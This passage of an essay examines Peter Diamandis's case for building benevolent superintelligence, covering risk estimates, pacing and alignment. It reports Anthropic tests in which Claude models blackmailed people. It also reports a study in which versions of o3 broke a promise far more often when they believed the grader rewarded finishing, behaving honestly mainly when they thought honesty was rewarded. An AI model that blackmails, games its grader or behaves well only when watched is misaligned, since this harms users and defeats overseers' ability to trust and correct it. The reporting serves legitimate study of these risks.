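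But Soares was partly right. Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Together these results favour Gawdat's argument about upbringing over the claim that benevolence comes with intelligence. Kutasov and colleagues found Opus 4 more prone to this behaviour than Sonnet 4, the less capable of Anthropic's two Claude 4 models. Better teaching improved the models. By May 2026, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the test, though Anthropic still called aligning highly intelligent models an unsolved problem.

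### Models that try to please the grader

A model that optimizes only for good scores would also do well on such a test. Developers improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader rewards some answers and not others. A model may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

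*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

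They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could be very honest, but only when it thought the grader wanted honesty. Its behaviour differed by 78 percentage points between the two conditions, compared with 16 for the early version. On 14 lower-stakes coding tests, such as choosing a code style, later versions also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers.

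Companies give the models they release safety training, so these figures do not describe a finished product. They show that training for ability can make a model focus more on its grader, even after it has been trained on a large amount of human writing about ethics. Gawdat's comparison with children allows for this, since some children behave well only while a parent is watching. A superintelligence like that would be a problem for Diamandis, who wants it to keep behaving well once nobody can supervise it.

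### The Future Vision XPRIZE

Fortune (2026) reported in March that Diamandis was tired of films like *Terminator* and *Ex Machina*, so he was launching the $3.5 million Future Vision XPRIZE for optimistic science fiction, with backing from Google. Entrants submitted a short film or a trailer of three minutes. XPRIZE (2026) offered the winner $100,000, plus $2.5 million towards making a feature film, and the four judges included the novelist Neal Stephenson.

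Diamandis has since presented the prize as a way to change AI as well as audiences. According to Foresight Institute's *Peter Diamandis on How AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood*, he calls the prize a direct response to Anthropic's findings about the cause of the blackmail, and wants to give AI a different future to learn from. But Anthropic published those findings in May 2026, two months after the prize launched. His original motive was probably the one he gave in the 2025 debate, when he complained that 99 percent of Hollywood films about the future are dystopian and said people need a positive vision to aim for.

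The Anthropic experiments are good evidence that stories can change how a model behaves, but they are not evidence that this prize will. The researchers trained their models directly on the stories. The smaller experiment used 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and a larger one used about 12,000 stories. The prize drew more than 2,500 entries. If each contained 300 words of speech, the total would be about a million tokens, mixed in with trillions of others in a developer's ordinary training data. A successful feature film would generate more text, as people reviewed and discussed it. Still, a company that wants to train its models on stories about kind AIs can have an AI write them, as Anthropic did.

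The content of the stories matters too. Anthropic's followed its constitution and described the reasoning behind a character's choices, which a three-minute trailer has little time to do. *The Gifted*, by a filmmaker who goes by Jeff Synthesized, won the Future Vision XPRIZE in September 2026. According to the plot summary in *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), an 11-year-old boy recreates his dead mother's voice in code, and something emerges across the town's networks that quietly cares for everyone. The story is hopeful, but a developer trying to teach its models to stay under supervision might not want them to learn from an AI that spreads through a town's computers on its own.

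## How he weighs the benefits against the risks

Diamandis doesn't expect a benevolent superintelligence to arrive in time to prevent all the harm people can do with AI. He wants to go ahead because he thinks a future without superintelligence would be even more dangerous.

### The dangers he accepts

In December 2023 he listed concerns about elections, job losses, disinformation and the turmoil at OpenAI, whose board had just fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. In 2024 he added the danger that one developer would take a decisive lead. Self-improving AI makes this more likely because it could widen a lead of a few months. If that happened, everyone would depend on that company having trained its AI well.

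By June 2025 he was most worried about malicious individuals, such as someone developing a new virus. He said on the Moonshots podcast that he had discussed the problem with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

The easy access to expertise that brings the benefits also brings the danger, as technology ethicist Tristan Harris argued at the 2024 summit, on a panel that Diamandis moderated. Harris said that the ability that makes AI a good biology tutor also lets it give instructions for a bioweapon (Moonshots, *AI Panel Discussion*, 2024). Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if they knew how. If only 50,000 people have the skill, probably none of them would. If all eight billion people have it, about 800 would, and a safeguard that stops 99 percent of them still misses eight.

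AI has also become much better at hacking. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

Diamandis worries less about governments. This is hard to defend, because two rational governments can still end up in a race that harms both. Gawdat described the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by pushing ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. He thought they would stop competing only once convinced that the race would ruin them both or that both would prosper. Diamandis replied that he wished people were that rational, though a few minutes later he called both countries rational actors.

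He also repeated Schmidt's view that people will not change course until a disaster frightens them, perhaps one like Three Mile Island, with a severity of two or three out of ten. Diamandis agreed, and compared humanity to a child who has to burn its fingers on the stove to learn. But no one can control how severe the first disaster will be, and an engineered virus could be far worse than Three Mile Island.

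### Gawdat's 12 to 15 years

Gawdat expects a bad period before AI takes over and stops people from killing one another. When Diamandis asked how far away that was, Gawdat said 12 years, then 12 to 15. Four months earlier, in the February Moonshots episode *AGI Is Here You Just Don't Realize It Yet* (2025), he had said the bad period would last roughly five to seven years, with trouble in finance, weapons, cybersecurity, jobs and several other areas. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one measured the time until abundance took hold. But he had also said that the turning point would come when people gave AI real authority to make decisions, which suggests that his forecast had roughly doubled.

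Diamandis did not dispute the new figure. It is a problem for his argument, because a superintelligence that takes charge around 2037 can't protect anyone from the attacks he expected by 2028. He could reply that people should get to superintelligence faster, but that would also give attackers better tools sooner, and defences such as vaccine factories take time to build.

Kotler objected to the whole plan. He said that wanting to "invent a code god to save you from yourselves" was maybe the craziest thing he had heard since an AI company's chief scientist asked an audience to trust him. He wanted a Manhattan Project-scale effort to teach people to cooperate, and thought humanity would probably die within 20 years without it. His alternative is no easier, and he did not explain how it would work. But he and Diamandis agree that humanity is in serious danger if it carries on as it is.

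### Can humanity survive without a superintelligence?

Diamandis's "mirror thesis" is that a benevolent superintelligence would greatly raise humanity's chance of surviving. It is his answer to the second of the two questions from the summit, whether humanity can survive without one. That is a good question because people often judge AI as if the world had no other dangers.

Weighing the benefits against the risks requires a probability for each, and Diamandis appears never to have given either. He cites Musk's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe from AI, and estimates of about 1 percent from Kurzweil and Ismail.

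For the dangers other than AI, the best-known figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from each of several causes:

- **Engineered pandemics:** 1 in 30
- **Unforeseen dangers from human activity:** 1 in 30
- **Other dangers from human activity:** 1 in 50
- **Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage:** 1 in 1,000 each
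- **All natural causes together:** about 1 in 10,000

These add up to about 9 percent. Ord put the risk from AI that does not share human values at 10 percent. In a 2024 follow-up, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he gave no new numbers.

The table combines the 9 percent figure with the estimates Diamandis relays, on the assumptions that the catastrophe Musk describes is existential and that superintelligence arrives early in the century.

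| Chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe | Total risk if it otherwise removes all other dangers | Total risk if it removes half of them | Total risk if it removes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 20% | 20% | 24% | 27% |

Without a superintelligence, the risk is 9 percent. If a superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is Kurzweil's and Ismail's figure, Diamandis is right as long as it removes at least a tenth of the other dangers. At Musk's figures, he is wrong on survival alone, even if a superintelligence that doesn't cause a catastrophe removes every other danger. He is also narrowly wrong at Ord's figure of 10 percent.

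The thesis also assumes that the superintelligence will be benevolent. If it is harmless but does nothing to protect people, the last column applies, and building it adds risk at every estimate.

None of these numbers is precise. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If they were all three times too low, the other dangers would total about 27 percent, and a benevolent superintelligence would be worth building even at Musk's estimate of 20 percent.

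Diamandis's argument is stronger than the table shows, because he said humanity would not survive "in the long run" without a superintelligence. A risk of 9 percent a century adds up to 17 percent over two centuries and 25 percent over three. If a superintelligence permanently ended the other dangers, even a one-time risk of 20 percent would eventually be worth taking. But people might reduce those dangers in other ways, and since the accumulated risk takes more than two centuries to exceed 20 percent, the argument is not a reason to build a superintelligence this decade.

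### Building it later

Diamandis tends to leave out a third choice, which is to build a superintelligence later and more safely. Suppose ten more years of safety research would cut the risk it poses from 10 percent to 5. Humanity would face about 0.9 percent of risk from everything else during those years, so the total would be just under 6 percent instead of 10. If the risk from superintelligence were only 1 percent to begin with, halving it would remove 0.5 percentage points, but waiting would add 0.9. The case for waiting therefore depends on the same probability as the mirror thesis.

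People would also die during the wait, about 60 million each year or 600 million in a decade. In the first example, waiting lowers the risk by about four percentage points, and four percent of everyone now alive is a little over 300 million people. If a superintelligence could have prevented more than about half of the deaths in that decade, waiting would lead to more deaths among people now alive than it prevented. A superintelligence probably couldn't prevent that many in its first few years, because new drugs take so long to test, and the calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survives. Still, this is the strongest argument for haste, and it appeals to people who care more about their own parents than about people in the distant future.

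In *The Real Fear Isn't AI*, a 2026 Metatrends post, Diamandis writes that the loudest critics of AI tend to live in places with good hospitals and schools and can wait through "another decade of hearings", while a mother in Lagos whose child has an undiagnosed heart defect cannot. He cites a World Health Organization forecast of a shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, and UNESCO's count of 273 million children and young people out of school.

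Diamandis's post makes a good case against keeping people from using AI, but a much weaker one against delaying superintelligence. The needs he describes are real, but meeting them does not require superintelligence. His examples all use AI that already exists. They include reading retinal scans, tutoring children, and forecasting the weather with Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. A country could put existing AI in every clinic and school while developers waited to build anything more powerful.

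Anthropic's Dario Amodei also worries about the harm of delay. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), John Collison asked him whether the bigger risk was that slower progress would leave people worse off. Amodei answered that members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later, but a year after the interview he called for a slowdown.

### Optimism as the safer mistake

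Diamandis thinks fear makes a bad future more likely, so he would rather err towards optimism. When *We Are as Gods* came out in April 2026, he told the podcaster James Altucher that the next pandemic would be one of fear about jobs and AI, and that a decade of dystopian films had helped to spread it. In *The Next Big Pandemic*, Altucher quotes him as saying that people who can picture only a dystopian future have no reason to want to live in it.

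In November, Diamandis compared societies to motorcyclists, who steer towards whatever they stare at. He added that stress chemicals weaken the part of the brain that plans, so frightened people think less well about a decade that needs careful thought. The advice about mindset in *We Are as Gods* fits this view. He told Keating on *Into the Impossible* that a brain is a neural net, which people train through their conversations and the books they read.

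This may be good advice for someone worried about losing a job. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to release a powerful model, who needs to know what could go wrong. A motorcyclist shouldn't stare at a pothole but does have to notice it to avoid it. Delaying a safe technology by five years out of fear would deprive people of five years of benefits, and many might die as a result. But building an unsafe superintelligence out of optimism would be harder to correct, because people may not get another try.

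Diamandis can be impatient with pessimists. When Keating brought up Adam Becker, a physicist turned journalist whose book attacks Silicon Valley's visions of the future, Diamandis said "what a loser". He then pointed to some of the roughly one hundred charts at the back of *We Are as Gods*, which show child mortality collapsing and life expectancy doubling, and asked what could have caused this if not technology.

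Technology deserves much of the credit, as do sewers and the governments that paid for them. But the charts aren't enough to settle how likely rare disasters are. A chart of life expectancy since 1945 rises steadily through the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close enough to nuclear war that both were frightened into installing a hotline.

### Whether anyone can slow AI down

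For years Diamandis held that nobody could stop AI, so people could only guide it. Gawdat told the 2024 summit panel that fear and greed made it impossible to slow down. In June 2025 Diamandis called progress unstoppable, with a billion dollars a day going into AI, but he did not sound happy about it, and he asked his guests what safety valves there were.

Kotler then asked Diamandis and Gawdat whether they would move to a planet where AI was developing at a tenth of the speed. Kotler said he would go at once, and Gawdat said he wanted to go back to 2016. Diamandis didn't say whether he would go, but he said he was worried about the next two to five years, which seems to be a reason for going.

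Gawdat suggested regulating how people use AI instead of how companies make it, just as the law punishes people who hit someone with a hammer but lets anyone make hammers. He would make it a crime to pass off an AI-made video as real. That could work for fake videos, but punishing someone after they release a virus would be too late to stop it.

Diamandis has shown little interest in regulation, and told Keating that he avoids policy and politics as much as he can. He expects AI to sort out old and conflicting laws, and when he builds something he plans to tell his AI to "make this lawful". This would save an honest founder a lot in legal fees, but it wouldn't stop the malicious users he worries about, who don't want to obey the law.

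The people building AI became more willing to slow down in 2026. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* that slowing AI to give humanity more time would probably be good, but there was no global agreement to do it. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the letter for asking governments to prepare to act later and for talking about pacing instead of a pause.

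Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, explained in a comment quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave AI advancing much faster than it does today. Such a slowdown would harm patients far less than a ten-year wait, but it would also give safety researchers far less time.

Amodei went further in September, telling CBS News that the speed of progress was a warning sign and a reason to slow down (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Altman and Musk agreed within a day or so, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026), but ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that others in the industry did not. Still, the race is harder to call unstoppable when several of the people running it say they want to slow down.

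Diamandis gave his own view in *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* (2026), which he published on 30 November after watching the historian Yuval Noah Harari debate Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. He agreed with Harari that the problem is pace, and wrote that the answer is to "pace progress deliberately rather than slam on the brakes". In March he had told Yusof that technology has no velocity knob, but in November he recommended two ways to control its speed.

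The first idea is a common speedometer for AI labs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that every lab track how well its models predict text and agree not to pass certain limits until it can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan replied in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The second idea, from Musk, is to have rival labs test each frontier model before its release. Rivals have a strong motive to find flaws, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Neither idea works unless someone can stop a lab that ignores the result.

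Diamandis still puts alignment ahead of control. Harari had argued that people are unlikely to keep control of something far more intelligent than they are. Diamandis answered "Maybe", and said that control alone was never the goal. He borrowed a comparison from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to a mother who is far more intelligent than her baby and wants only the best for it. But a developer can't be sure its AI cares about people in this way until it has watched the AI for some time while able to switch it off. Pachocki's limits are based on the same idea, so by supporting them Diamandis accepts that people need control at least until they have good evidence of alignment.

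He also wants labs to publish every quarter how much of their computing power goes to alignment. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team the next year. Diamandis complains that no independent test of alignment yet covers every frontier model. The closest thing to a report card he found was the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index, in which Anthropic got the top grade, a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek both got an F.
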